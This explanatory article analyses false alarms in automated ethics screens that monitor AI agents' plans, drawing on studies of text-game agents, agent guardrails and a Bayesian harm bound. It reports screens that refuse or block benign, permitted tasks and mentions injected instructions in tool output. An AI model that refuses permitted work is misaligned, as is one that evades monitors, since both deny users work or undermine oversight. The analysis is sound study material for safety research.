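# Costs of false alarms in automated ethics screening of AI plans

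## How plans are screened and how false alarms are counted

In automated ethics screening, an AI system called the planner proposes plans or actions, and an automated check called the screen judges each one for harm before or while the system carries it out. Depending on the field, engineers call the screen a monitor, guardrail, guard, classifier or shield. In current AI agents, which work through software tools such as email and databases, the planner is usually a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots). The screen may be another such model or a short list of fixed rules. A false alarm occurs when the screen flags an acceptable plan.

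False alarms cause three problems. They leave the planner with fewer plans to choose from, and they shift its search toward unusual plans that happen to pass. They also cause alert fatigue, in which reviewers stop reading flags carefully after seeing many false ones.

### A planner, a screen and a threshold

Suppose a manager asks an office agent to clear out old customer records. The planner drafts a plan: find every customer with no purchase in seven years, copy those records to an archive, and delete them from the live database. Before the plan runs, the screen estimates the probability that it is harmful. The company has set a threshold of 0.5, so the screen flags any plan that scores higher. This plan scores 0.6, because mass deletion of customer data looks much like sabotage. If the company no longer has any reason to keep the records, the flag is a false alarm. A month later, the batch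 includes the file of a customer who is suing the company. The planner describes the job as routine maintenance, and the plan scores 0.3. The screen doesn't flag it, and the agent deletes evidence, so this error counts as a miss.

Screens differ in how much of a plan they examine. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that verifies a whole plan before any of it runs. In one example, the planner writes a procedure for cancelling an airline reservation, and the rules require a check that the passenger has not already flown. The system rejects the plan because no path through the procedure contains that check. Other screens examine one action at a time. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a collection of 1,000 action sequences for testing monitors, sets a harder task. The monitor is given only the opening steps, each defensible on its own, and must predict whether the sequence will end in something unethical.

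Screens also differ in what they have to decide. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, describes an assistant that sends email and moves money under three policies. One caps the total it may transfer to any recipient in a day, and another forbids any message after the user has revoked access. Software can check both exactly, given a trusted clock and a correct history. The third forbids emailing personal information to unapproved recipients, and whether a message "contains personal information" is a judgment that a model can get wrong in either direction. Most ethical questions about a plan require this kind of judgment. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, describe a calendar agent that moves a meeting because its user has a medical appointment, then emails colleagues a notice that discloses what the appointment is for. A language model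 that screens outgoing mail might catch this, but it might also fail to recognize that the appointment's title is sensitive, or block a harmless notice.

### What follows a flag

The strictest response to an alarm is a hard stop, which blocks the action. A screen can instead ask a person to confirm it. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), which presents a language for writing such rules, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The address book may later contain other Bobs, so the rule pauses any transfer to someone who is not a verified family member until the user confirms it. A person who goes ahead despite a warning overrides it.

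A screen can also send the plan back for revision. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, trained a screen to answer "proceed", "refuse" or "update". If it answers "update", the planner receives the screen's written comments and drafts a new plan, which the screen checks again, up to a fixed number of attempts. They designed this for plans that mix a legitimate request with a harmful instruction planted by an attacker, since blocking the whole plan would discard the legitimate part too. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a similar loop, but once the agent has used up its retries, the guardrail permanently blocks the action and sends a person the full history.

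Finally, a screen can simply log the event or notify someone, without interfering with the action. Traditional intrusion detection, which searches a computer network's records for signs of a break-in, works this way.

How much trouble a false alarm causes depends heavily on which of these responses follows. In the office example, a block leaves the records where they are and the manager's request undone, while a question takes a minute of the manager's time. A revision takes some computing and may produce a clumsier plan, and a log entry takes up nobody's time until somebody has to read it. Doshi and colleagues accordingly sort actions into tiers, so that the system denies some outright, allows others without asking, and asks the user only about ambiguous or high-stakes ones.

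### The error measures and the base rate

Each screened plan is either harmful or acceptable, and the screen either flags it or lets it pass. That gives four outcomes: a true alarm, a miss, a false alarm and a correct pass. Four rates summarise them.

- The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable plans that the screen flags.
- The miss rate is the share of harmful plans that it lets through. One minus the miss rate is the detection rate.
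- Precision is the share of flags that point to a truly harmful plan.
- The base rate is the share of all plans that are harmful before any screening.

People easily confuse the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless plans that get flagged, with the share of flags that are false. The two differ greatly when harm is rare. The table gives the average result for 10,000 plans, one of them harmful, under a screen that catches 90% of harmful plans and has a false-positive rate of 1%.

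| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful plans | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Acceptable plans | 100 | 9,899 | 9,999 |

There are about 100 false alarms for 0.9 true ones. Precision is 0.9 divided by 100.9, or just under 1%, even though the screen is right about 99% of acceptable plans. In general, with base rate b, detection rate d and false-positive rate a,

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)a).

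The classic statement of the problem comes from a computer security paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000). It starts with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The paper then considers a small computer installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected people to ignore the alarms by then. He assumed these frequencies, but even if they were very different, precision would still depend far more on the false-positive rate than on the detection rate, as long as harm was rare.

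The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. *PreAct-Bench* calculates that if 8% of cases are harmful, a detector that is right about 90% of harmful and 90% of harmless cases would be correct in only 44% of its flags. (The 8% is an estimate for malicious requests from chatbot users, used because the rate at which agents misbehave is unknown.) *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) shows that a test set can greatly overstate precision. Its detectors reached a precision of 0.97 to 0.99 on a test set in which 87% of runs were failures. One of them caught 63% of failures at a false-positive rate of 10%. Its precision would fall to 0.25 if 5% of runs failed, and to 0.06 if 1% did.

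A screen's false-positive rate depends on which acceptable plans it receives. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), three detectors flagged difficult but harmless runs more often than ordinary harmless ones. With the same screen and threshold, an office where the agent mostly books rooms will see fewer false alarms than one where it mostly deletes things.

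A screen with low precision can still be useful. In the worked example, a reviewer who reads only the flagged plans examines 1% of all plans and finds 90% of the harmful ones, so a flagged plan is roughly ninety times as likely to be harmful as a plan picked at random. Whether the screen is worth using depends on the review budget, which is the number of cases people have time to examine, and on whether they read the hundredth flag as carefully as the first. *Structural Baselines* concludes that operators should set the threshold by how many alerts their staff can handle.

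### Many checks in one task

An agent may act dozens of times in the course of one task, and a screen that checks every action has dozens of chances to raise a false alarm. If each check on an acceptable action has probability a of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one in n checks is

1 − (1 − a)^n.

One check passes with probability 1 − a, and all n pass with probability (1 − a)^n, so the probability that at least one does not pass is 1 − (1 − a)^n. Ray uses the same formula for misses, to find how likely it is that at least one of a series of harmful actions goes undetected. The formula also fits the way some researchers score their screens. *DreamGuard* (2026), for example, counts a safe run as a false positive if the guardrail intervenes at any step.

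| Checks in the task | a = 0.1% | a = 1% | a = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 22.6% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% | 92.3% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 99.4% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 86.6% | over 99.9% |

If each step of a task is checked once and errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 1% per check interrupts about 5% of acceptable five-step tasks and about 63% of acceptable hundred-step tasks. To keep the hundred-step figure to 5%, the rate per check would have to be about 0.05%.

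Independence is a strong assumption here because the steps of one task resemble one another. If the word "delete" triggers a false alarm once, it will probably do so again. False alarms then cluster in some tasks and leave others with none, so the chance that a task has at least one can be well below the table's figure, though never below *a*.

A designer can set the threshold for whole tasks rather than single checks. *E-valuator* (2025) describes a procedure that takes runs known to have gone well, records the highest score each reached at any step, and sets the threshold so that only the tolerated share of those scores exceeds it. This keeps false alarms to that share of successful tasks, however the errors at different steps depend on one another, provided that future tasks resemble the recorded ones. The threshold is higher than it would be for a single check, so the screen misses more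 real problems.

### How the feasible set shrinks

The feasible set is the set of plans that remain after the screen removes those it flags. Say there are three acceptable ways to clear the customer records: delete them, move them to an archive that deletes them after a year, or remove the names and keep the sales figures. The screen has a false-positive rate of 10%.

Suppose the screen wrongly blocks each of the three plans 10% of the time. If its errors are independent, it blocks all three, and the manager's request fails, 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if bulk handling of customer data triggers the errors and all three plans involve it, the screen blocks either all of them or none. The request then fails 10% of the time, which is a hundred times as often.

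Both cases have a false-positive rate of 10%, and an average of 2.7 acceptable plans survive in each. The difference that matters to the planner is whether the screen makes the same mistake about every route to the same goal, which a test that scores plans one by one cannot detect. Extra alternatives don't help much when errors are correlated, because a fourth or a tenth way of handling the records in bulk would be rejected for the same reason. If errors were independent, each further plan would cut the risk of the screen rejecting every acceptable plan by a factor of ten.

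Harmful plans that the screen misses also stay in the feasible set. If the screen blocks every acceptable plan, these may be the only ones left. What the planner does then depends on how it responds to a block, which error rates on single plans don't measure.

### Where to put the threshold

A lower threshold catches more harmful plans but also flags more acceptable ones. Ray shows that, for a given body of information about a plan, each miss rate has a smallest possible false-positive rate, which no rule or combination of rules using the same information can beat. Without better information, designers who have reached this limit can only choose which combination of miss rate and false-positive rate to accept.

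Decision theory answers in terms of cost. Let p be the probability that a plan is harmful, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and count correct decisions as free. Flagging the plan has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, because the flag is a mistake only if the plan is acceptable. Passing it has an expected cost of pM. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > F / (F + M).

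The rule is a simple case of one that Elkan derived for automated classifiers in general in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). He points out that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate. Similarly, a sensible screening policy will produce some false alarms, so a count of them does not by itself show that the threshold is badly set.

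*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) assigns a loss of 20 to a false alarm and 80 to a miss, so the threshold for flagging a plan is a probability of harm of 20 / (20 + 80), or 0.2. If the probability of harm is 0.3, flagging the plan has an expected loss of 0.7 × 20 = 14, and passing it has an expected loss of 0.3 × 80 = 24. The screen should therefore flag the plan, even though it is probably harmless.

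Asking a person also has a cost. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which concerns filters for poisoned documents, adds a separate cost for each case sent to a reviewer, because otherwise the best policy would be to refer everything. Under the corresponding rule in *Act or Escalate?* (2026), an agent asks when the question costs less than the probability of being wrong multiplied by the cost of being wrong. In the example above, if a question to the manager costs 5 and the manager always judges correctly, the lowest-cost policy is to pass plans with a probability of harm below 6.25%, ask about those up to 75%, and block the rest.

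All of this requires p to be a real probability, and a screen's raw score often is not. Developers commonly train screens on data with a much higher share of harmful examples than ordinary use. Elkan gives a correction for the changed base rate, assuming that harmful and acceptable cases each look the same as before and only their proportions have changed. Suppose half the training examples were harmful and the screen scores a plan at 0.9. If only one plan in 10,000 is harmful in ordinary use, the corrected probability is about 0.09%. The original score would have to be 0.9996 to reach the 20% threshold.

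How bad a miss is compared with a false alarm matters just as much. If the company decides that a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold drops to about 0.01% and the plan at 0.09% is worth flagging after all. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* leaves this ratio to whoever governs the system, because the data don't determine it.

### When people dispute the label

The measures above assume that someone knows which plans were harmful. In fault detection, that is usually a fair assumption. Anyone can look at the airline procedure that *Soteria* rejected and see whether it contained the required check. Ethics screening often has no such fact to consult, and some results that a test counts as false alarms are disagreements about the standard.

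Human raters often disagree about ethical judgments. Their agreement is measured on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *PreAct-Bench* asked people with relevant education or training to judge its sequences of actions and found an average agreement of about 0.47. It attributes the disagreement partly to ethical ambiguity, not just to careless rating. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three raters read 100 everyday dilemmas. Their agreement was only 0.32 to 0.36 on which action was preferable, but 0.92 on what would benefit the person described.

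So the problem is more with the question than with the raters. Raters agree on narrow questions elsewhere too. *ABHBench* (2026) had three of its authors rate 63 possible actions in stories about androids, and their agreement was 0.94 on whether an action was harmless and 0.80 on whether it was obedient. One dispute was over whether an android disobeys when she escapes through a window from an owner who is attacking her. They settled it by agreeing to count only explicit commands and clear legal norms. Raters who work together on one paper will probably agree more than strangers would, and this rule makes the labels consistent without deciding whether she acted rightly.

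Disputed labels affect the error counts. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), new annotators relabeled prompts from a widely used safety collection and matched its original labels on only 72.5% of them. They judged 15.2% of the prompts harmful that the collection had marked safe, and 12.3% safe that it had marked harmful. Scored against the old labels, a screen whose judgments matched theirs would show many "false alarms". *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that the flag looked more defensible than the label in a notable portion of its own screen's false positives, though developers who grade their own screen's mistakes have a reason to see it that way. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), also written by its screen's developers, found the reverse in its tests. Annotators had leaned toward marking borderline cases harmful, which inflated the count of misses and left most of the false positives standing as real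 errors. The direction of the bias evidently varies with the collection, so it would not be safe to discount reported false-positive rates in general.

When harm is rare, even a little disagreement about labels makes the count unreliable. If reasonable people would dispute one label in a hundred, about 100 of 10,000 plans would have disputed labels. The worked example has about as many false alarms, and only about one harmful plan.

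Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, separate three sources of disagreement, and the office agent can illustrate each. A reviewer may misread the task and judge the manager's request instead of the agent's plan. The policy may be vague, since it requires keeping records that "may be needed" without specifying by whom. Or two reviewers may understand the plan and the policy but still disagree, because one puts a customer's privacy first and the other cares more that the company can answer for its past conduct. Better training of reviewers fixes misreadings, and clearer wording fixes vagueness, though Oesterling and colleagues concede that clarifying a policy often means taking sides in a dispute about values. Differences in values call for deliberation about whose view the screen should apply.

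The usual practice of taking a majority vote among annotators hides which of these has occurred. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which had three people judge each item, uses the majority label as a practical point of comparison and states that it is not moral truth. A false-positive rate computed from such labels measures how often the screen objected to something that at least two of the three annotators accepted.

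## A moral filter on agents that play text games

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, tested an ethics screen in text adventures, games in which the player types commands such as "open door" and reads what happens next. They gave a game-playing agent an "artificial conscience", a language model that scores each possible command for immorality before the agent chooses one. The agent behaved less immorally with the screen and got about as far in the games as without it. Because the screen flagged many harmless commands, this result seems to count against the claim that false alarms are costly.

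### The agent, the classifier and the penalty

The base agent, CALM, has two parts. A language model trained on transcripts of people playing other games proposes commands that suit the current scene, and a second network learns by playing which of them lead to points. Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Keep CALM and Explore*, chose this design because a game such as *Zork I* recognises 697 words, which allow roughly 200 billion four-word commands, nearly all of them useless. Their agent considers 30 commands at a time, and the second network gives each one a Q-value, an estimate of the points that will follow from it. The agent then picks a command with probability proportional to e^Q, so one extra point of Q-value makes a command about 2.7 times as likely.

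Hendrycks and colleagues built the conscience from RoBERTa, an older language model, which they trained further on short everyday scenarios labeled right or wrong. For each candidate command, the model receives only the word "I", the command and a full stop. It gets no description of the scene, so "I take lantern." has the same score whoever owns the lantern. The model was right 63.4% of the time on a hard set of moral test questions.

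The screen then lowers the Q-value of any command whose score passes a threshold:

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ]

Here c is the recent history of the game, a is the command, f(a) is its immorality score and τ is the threshold. The term in brackets equals 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, and γ is the size of the penalty. The technique is called policy shaping because it changes how the agent chooses commands and leaves the game's rewards unchanged. Hendrycks and colleagues set γ to 10, which they describe as effectively a ban because it divides a penalized command's odds by e^10, or about 22,000.

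To set the threshold, the researchers generated 100 commands at each step of an expert's solution to each game and chose the score, 0.39, at which the classifier flagged 10% of the acceptable ones. At this false-positive rate, if all 30 of CALM's candidates are acceptable, the screen wrongly flags three of them on average. The classifier separates good commands from bad ones only moderately well. It scores an immoral command higher than an acceptable one in 72.5% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

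### One game state

Suppose the agent is in its own locked cabin on a sinking ship, with an unconscious sailor on the floor. CALM generates four commands. All the numbers are made up except the threshold and the penalty.

| Command | Q | Score | Q′ | Chance, no screen | Chance, screen | Chance, perfect screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| break window | 6 | 0.62 | −4 | 65.7% | 0.03% | 86.7% |
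| take sailor's ring | 5 | 0.81 | −5 | 24.2% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| open locker | 4 | 0.08 | 4 | 8.9% | 88.0% | 11.7% |
| examine map | 2 | 0.03 | 2 | 1.2% | 11.9% | 1.6% |

Breaking the window harms nobody and is the quickest way out, but "I break window." resembles vandalism, so the screen flags it along with the theft. The agent opens the locker instead. The false alarm delays the agent by only a move or two if the locker holds the cabin key, but if the locker is empty, the agent sinks with the ship.

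The penalty still allows the agent to choose a flagged command. Only the differences between Q-values affect the agent's choice, so if the screen flagged all four commands, each would lose 10 points and the agent would choose as it does without a screen. A flagged command also remains the most likely choice if its Q-value before the penalty is more than 10 points above that of every unflagged command.

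### Results with the learned screen and the oracle

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the screen on 25 games by Infocom, a leading publisher of text adventures in the 1980s. Students learned the games' programming language and spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of source code to label every morally significant action. Each label records whether the action is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Killing a person is a 3, theft a 2 and trespassing a 1. An action counts as bad if it has a bad aspect, even if something else might justify it.

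The immorality measure adds up the seriousness of all the harm to others in one playthrough of at most 100 actions. Completion is the share of the remaining points that the agent collects. Each agent started every game from five places, between the opening and 80% of the way through the expert's solution, which made 125 runs per method. In the "oracle" version, the students' labels replace the classifier, so the screen makes no false alarms or misses as judged by those labels.

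| Agent | Immorality | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among CALM's commands | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| CALM without a screen | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| CALM with the learned screen | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| CALM with the oracle screen | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

The learned screen reduced immorality by 39% on average, with reductions in 22 of the 25 games. (The paper's text gives 64% and 23 games, which do not match its tables.) The oracle is perfect only if its annotators' judgments are taken as correct. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers judge 210 of the labelled situations in context, and the crowdworkers agreed with the good-or-bad label 67% of the time.

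The oracle's score of 0.13 means that CALM's candidates nearly always included an alternative to the harmful command. The learned screen achieved about 41% of the oracle's reduction. Most of the shortfall must come from harmful commands the screen missed, since the agent hardly ever picks one that the screen has flagged.

Completion is harder to interpret because false alarms and misses affect it in opposite ways. False alarms lower it by removing useful, harmless commands. Correct flags also lower it, because the games reward some immoral actions, which made up 17.2% of the actions that earned points in the experts' solutions. Misses raise it by leaving those points available. The learned screen averaged 3.64%, just above the oracle's 3.52%. This could mean that it lost points to false alarms and regained them through misses, or that neither had much effect.

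An experiment could separate these effects by starting with the oracle and randomly flagging 10%, then 20%, of acceptable commands while keeping misses at zero. None of the study's six versions of the conscience does this. The closest is a variant without a threshold, which penalizes every command by ten times its immorality score, so a harmless command with a score of 0.3 loses 3 points. Completion fell to 3.08%, about 16% below the unscreened agent, and immorality was 2.42, worse than with the threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the lower completion to noise from the imperfect classifier. So classifier errors can hurt this agent's performance, and the threshold seems to have prevented much of the damage by ignoring low scores.

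### Why completion barely changed

CALM collected less than 4% of the available points. An agent that gets stuck so early probably meets few of the puzzles that have only one solution, where a false alarm would do the most damage. Completion also changed substantially in some individual games, which the average does not show. It fell in 11 games and rose in 13, dropping from 4.40% to 2.30% in *Sherlock* and rising from 1.79% to 3.57% in *Enchanter*. One run from each starting place is too few to tell how much of this was chance.

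Far stronger players now exist. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the same 25 games. GPT-5 reached 37.8% progress unaided and 70.0% with the games' official hint booklets. This measure counts story checkpoints, so it isn't directly comparable with CALM's points. Phan and colleagues scored harmful actions but did not test a moral screen. Nobody has shown how a 10% false-positive rate affects a player that can get most of the way through these games.

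CALM also had plenty of alternatives. If the screen flags three harmless candidates out of 30, 27 remain, and in many scenes several of those will work. But sometimes only one command works. In one room of *Zork I*, "move rug" uncovers a trap door, and a false alarm on that command would leave the door hidden no matter how many others passed.

Restricting an agent's choice of commands can even improve its performance. Ammanabrolu and colleagues applied moral judgments at an earlier stage, to the model that proposes commands. During training they gave less weight to examples that a moral classifier considered bad, so the model learned not to suggest such actions. Task performance rose by 4% and harmful behaviour fell by 25% compared with previous methods. Performance may have improved because the agent had fewer pointless commands to try. However, this design makes false alarms harder to count,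 because a harmless command that the model has learned not to propose never produces a flag.

The Jiminy Cricket result is therefore good evidence that a screen with many false alarms need not hurt a weak agent when the agent has many options and the penalty cancels out if every option is flagged. It provides little evidence about what happens when a screen blocks outright the only route to a capable agent's goal.

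### The trade-off in MACHIAVELLI

Moral filtering had a clearer downside in a later benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023. It contains 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes, in which the player picks from a list of actions. Its labels cover ethical violations such as deception and killing, the pursuit of power, and harm to other characters' wellbeing. Pan and colleagues compared an agent trained only to collect points with one that had an artificial conscience during training, using the same kind of thresholded penalty as in Jiminy Cricket.

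Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained both agents again on ten of the games. They also tried a method that needs no retraining. At each move, it blends the points-seeking agent's choice probabilities with those of a moral classifier.

| Agent | Points (% of maximum) | Violations (random agent = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 |
| Seeks points only | 29.7 | 162 |
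| Conscience during training | 27.7 | 106 |
| Half points-seeking, half classifier | 15.6 | 100 |
| Classifier alone | 11.9 | 95 |
| True labels | 13.1 | 82 |

Training agents with a conscience reduced their points by 7% and their violations by 35%. Blending in the classifier after training lost nearly half the points and did little more to reduce total violations. That total somewhat understates the method's effect, because each run steered against only one kind of wrongdoing. For instance, steering by the classifier alone reduced killing to half the random agent's level.

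These classifiers raised many false alarms. The one for killing caught 94% of real cases, but its reported scores imply a precision of about 11%, so roughly eight flags in nine were wrong. The implied precision for stealing is 6%. Mujtaba and colleagues accepted the false alarms because they considered misses the greater risk in these games.

False alarms can't explain most of the lost points. The agent that followed the true labels raised no false alarms and still earned only 13.1%. It ignored points, and some scenes let the player advance only by doing something wrong. The classifier alone earned 1.2 percentage points less, a gap no larger than the standard deviation of its results. As in Jiminy Cricket, the score doesn't separate points lost to errors from points lost by behaving well in a game that rewards bad behaviour.

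### Newer screens that count wrongly blocked tasks

Recent studies of language-model agents measure false alarms more directly. *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest successor to the artificial conscience, a "superego" language model that checks an agent's plans against written ethical rules before the agent carries them out. In tests on AgentHarm, a collection of harmful and benign tasks for agents, the screen at first raised refusals of benign tasks from about 5% to 75% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 2.3% to 52.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.

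Some of these refusals were made on the grounds that the agent lacked the means to do the task, which is not an ethical concern. Watson and colleagues rewrote the instructions to rule out such refusals. They also added that people should be assumed to have permission to use accounts they can access, and that automated posting should not be treated as spam in itself. With Claude Sonnet 4, the refusal rate for benign tasks fell to 2.27%, the same as without a screen. For harmful tasks it was 96.6%, compared with 100% for an earlier version and 72.0% with no screen. Watson and colleagues revised the rules after examining errors on the same tasks, so the false-positive rate on new tasks may well be higher.

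Between revisions, the researchers read 19 of the refusals that the test counted as false alarms. They judged 11 appropriate, 3 debatable and 5 mistaken. One task that the test labeled benign was to download other people's YouTube videos and repost them.

A refusal rate does not measure how much useful work was lost. To measure that, researchers need to run the same tasks with and without the screen, as two studies of more general safety screens have done. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) gave an agent 45 ordinary computer tasks with a tempting unsafe shortcut, such as deleting a user's whole browsing history when the request covered only YouTube. The agent completed 62.2% of them safely, with or without the screen. The screen turned one unsafe run into a safe one but halted another that had succeeded without it. A false alarm can therefore stop a successful task without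 changing the average, and the nearly unchanged completion in Jiminy Cricket could hide many such losses.

*AgentGuard* (2026) reports a larger performance loss from a screen on a coding agent. In 100 of 300 comparisons, the screen made the agent safer without reducing legitimate work. In 29 it made the agent safer but reduced legitimate work, and in 25 it only reduced legitimate work. The completion rate for benign tasks fell from 49% to 42%.

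Sun and colleagues measured how much legitimate work their screen saves by asking for revised plans, compared with a screen that only judges plans safe or unsafe. Attackers had planted instructions in the output of the agent's tools, and many of the flags were therefore correct. An agent running on Qwen3-32B completed 0.6% of the users' own requests with the verdict-only screen and 61.6% with the screen that asked for revisions, while the attackers' success rate rose from 4.2% to 6.1%. With GPT-5.1, the gain in completed requests was smaller, from 52.3% to 72.8%, and the attackers' success rate rose more, from 3.5% to 11.4%.

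## A harm bound that can reject almost every action

The moral classifier in Jiminy Cricket could err in either direction. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a screen designed never to underestimate harm, which leads to more false alarms. Because the true theory of the world is unknown, the screen keeps a list of theories that fit the evidence reasonably well and rejects an action if any of them gives too high a probability of harm.

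### The bound in symbols

A theory, written τ, predicts both what the system will observe and how likely harm is. Each theory starts with a prior weight P(τ). Theories that predict the observations well gain weight and the others lose it, which gives each a posterior weight P(τ | Z), where Z is everything observed so far. The screen ranks the theories from heaviest to lightest and draws up a shortlist, S_α. A theory belongs on it if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. The bound is then

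P(harm | x, Z, τ*) ≤ max P(harm | x, Z, τ), taken over all τ in S_α.

The left side is the probability that action x causes harm under the true theory τ*, which nobody knows. The right side is the highest probability of harm under any shortlisted theory, which the screen can calculate. The screen rejects the action if this bound exceeds a threshold C.

If α is smaller than δP(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the inequality holds at every step and for every action. In the proof, the true theory may lose weight when the observations happen to favour a rival, but the chance that its weight ever drops below δ times its starting value is at most δ. Otherwise its weight stays above α, which keeps it on the shortlist, so the maximum over the shortlist is at least as high as the true theory's estimate.

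The setting α controls caution and is not the false-positive rate. The two are related because lowering α adds theories to the shortlist, and for the same evidence, an extra theory can add rejections but not remove any.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also derived a simpler rule for independent observations from a process that never changes. The rule picks the theory whose posterior weight multiplied by its harm probability is highest, and uses that theory's harm probability as the estimate. After enough observations, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm, but the result does not include the number of observations needed.

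### Three theories about one deletion

Suppose the office agent proposes to delete the old customer records, and the screen has three theories about them. The threshold C is 0.2.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs the records | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| An auditor may ask for some of them | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.008 |
| A customer in the records is suing | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

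Averaging sums the products to get a 3.5% probability of harm, so a screen that averages accepts the deletion. With α at 0.01, all three theories make the shortlist. The highest estimate among them is 90%, so the cautious screen rejects the deletion. The product rule also selects the lawsuit theory and rejects the deletion.

If α is 0.05, the lawsuit theory drops off the shortlist, the highest estimate falls to 10%, and the deletion goes ahead. If the three theories started with equal weights, however, an α of 0.05 weakens the guarantee to just under 85%. An α of 0.01 is low enough for a 95% guarantee, because 0.05 × 1/3 is about 0.017.

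If the posterior weights are right, about 96% of such rejections are false alarms, and the cost-based threshold rule justifies them only if a miss is at least 28 times as bad as a false alarm. But if a customer is suing, the risk is 90%, and averaging has reduced the estimate to 3.5%.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested their rules on a bandit, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among "arms" with unknown rewards. Each of the ten arms had a random selection of ten possible features. The agent could observe the features but not which of them were rewarding. An arm's average reward was the number of its rewarding features, and each pull added random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent initially assigned equal probability to all 1,024 possible combinations of rewarding features, updated these probabilities after each pull, and favoured arms with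 a high expected reward.

If a reward exceeded the best arm's average, the bandit exploded and the agent died. Arms with higher average rewards were therefore more dangerous. The best arm exploded on half its pulls, an arm with an average one point lower on 16%, and an arm with an average two points lower on 2.3%. An episode lasted at most 25 pulls and ended early if the agent died or the screen rejected all ten arms.

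The experiment compared four screens, each of which rejected an arm if its estimate of harm exceeded C:

- The posterior predictive screen averaged over all theories.
- The product screen used the rule for independent observations, although the game broke that assumption because the agent's choices changed as it learned.
- The shortlist screen used the highest estimate in S_α.
- The "cheating" screen knew the true theory.

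The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and recorded average rewards and deaths at different values of C. The cheating screen had no deaths when C was low enough, but a moderately high death rate at C = 0.1. Even a screen with access to the truth allows small risks, and the researchers note that a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls would kill the agent in about 93% of episodes. Avoiding deaths therefore requires a much lower threshold, which makes overestimates of risk more damaging. At its most cautious setting, the shortlist screen rejected almost all actions, and the agent earned little reward.

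Suppose the bandit explodes at rewards above 4 and the screen is given that threshold. A 95% guarantee requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. At that setting, all 1,024 theories are on the shortlist when an episode starts. For any arm, one of these theories has every feature adding to the reward.

| Features on the arm | Averaged estimate of harm | Highest estimate on the shortlist |
|---|---|---|
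| 1 | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| 4 | 8.0% | 50% |
| 5 | 16.1% | 84.1% |

At C = 0.1, averaging allows arms with up to four features, or 38% of all possible arms, while the shortlist screen allows arms with at most two, or 5.5%. The screen often rejects all ten arms, which ends the episode before the first pull, with no death and no reward. Similarly, some robots stop moving when their planners find every path unsafe.

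### Why the estimate stays too high

Raising C makes the screen more permissive but does not make its estimates more accurate. For example, an arm with four features, two of which yield a reward, explodes on 2.3% of pulls. The shortlist screen starts with an estimate of 50% for this arm and rejects it at every threshold below 50%.

Raising α can still leave the estimate far above the true risk. At α = 0.1, the shortlist initially holds only ten of the equally weighted theories. If these ten are a random selection, there is a 98% chance that under at least one of them, three or more of the arm's four features pay. In that case, the estimate is at least 15.9%, about seven times the true risk. The guarantee also no longer holds, because α is far above the limit.

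More data should correct these errors, because theories that predict badly lose weight. A few pulls of the four-feature arm would discredit the theory that all its features add to the reward, but the screen forbids those pulls. The agent can learn about the arm only from permitted arms that share its features. Outside the game, data may never tell some theories apart. A theory that matches the true one on everything observed so far, but predicts disaster from an action nobody has tried, keeps its weight relative to the true theory however much data accumulates.

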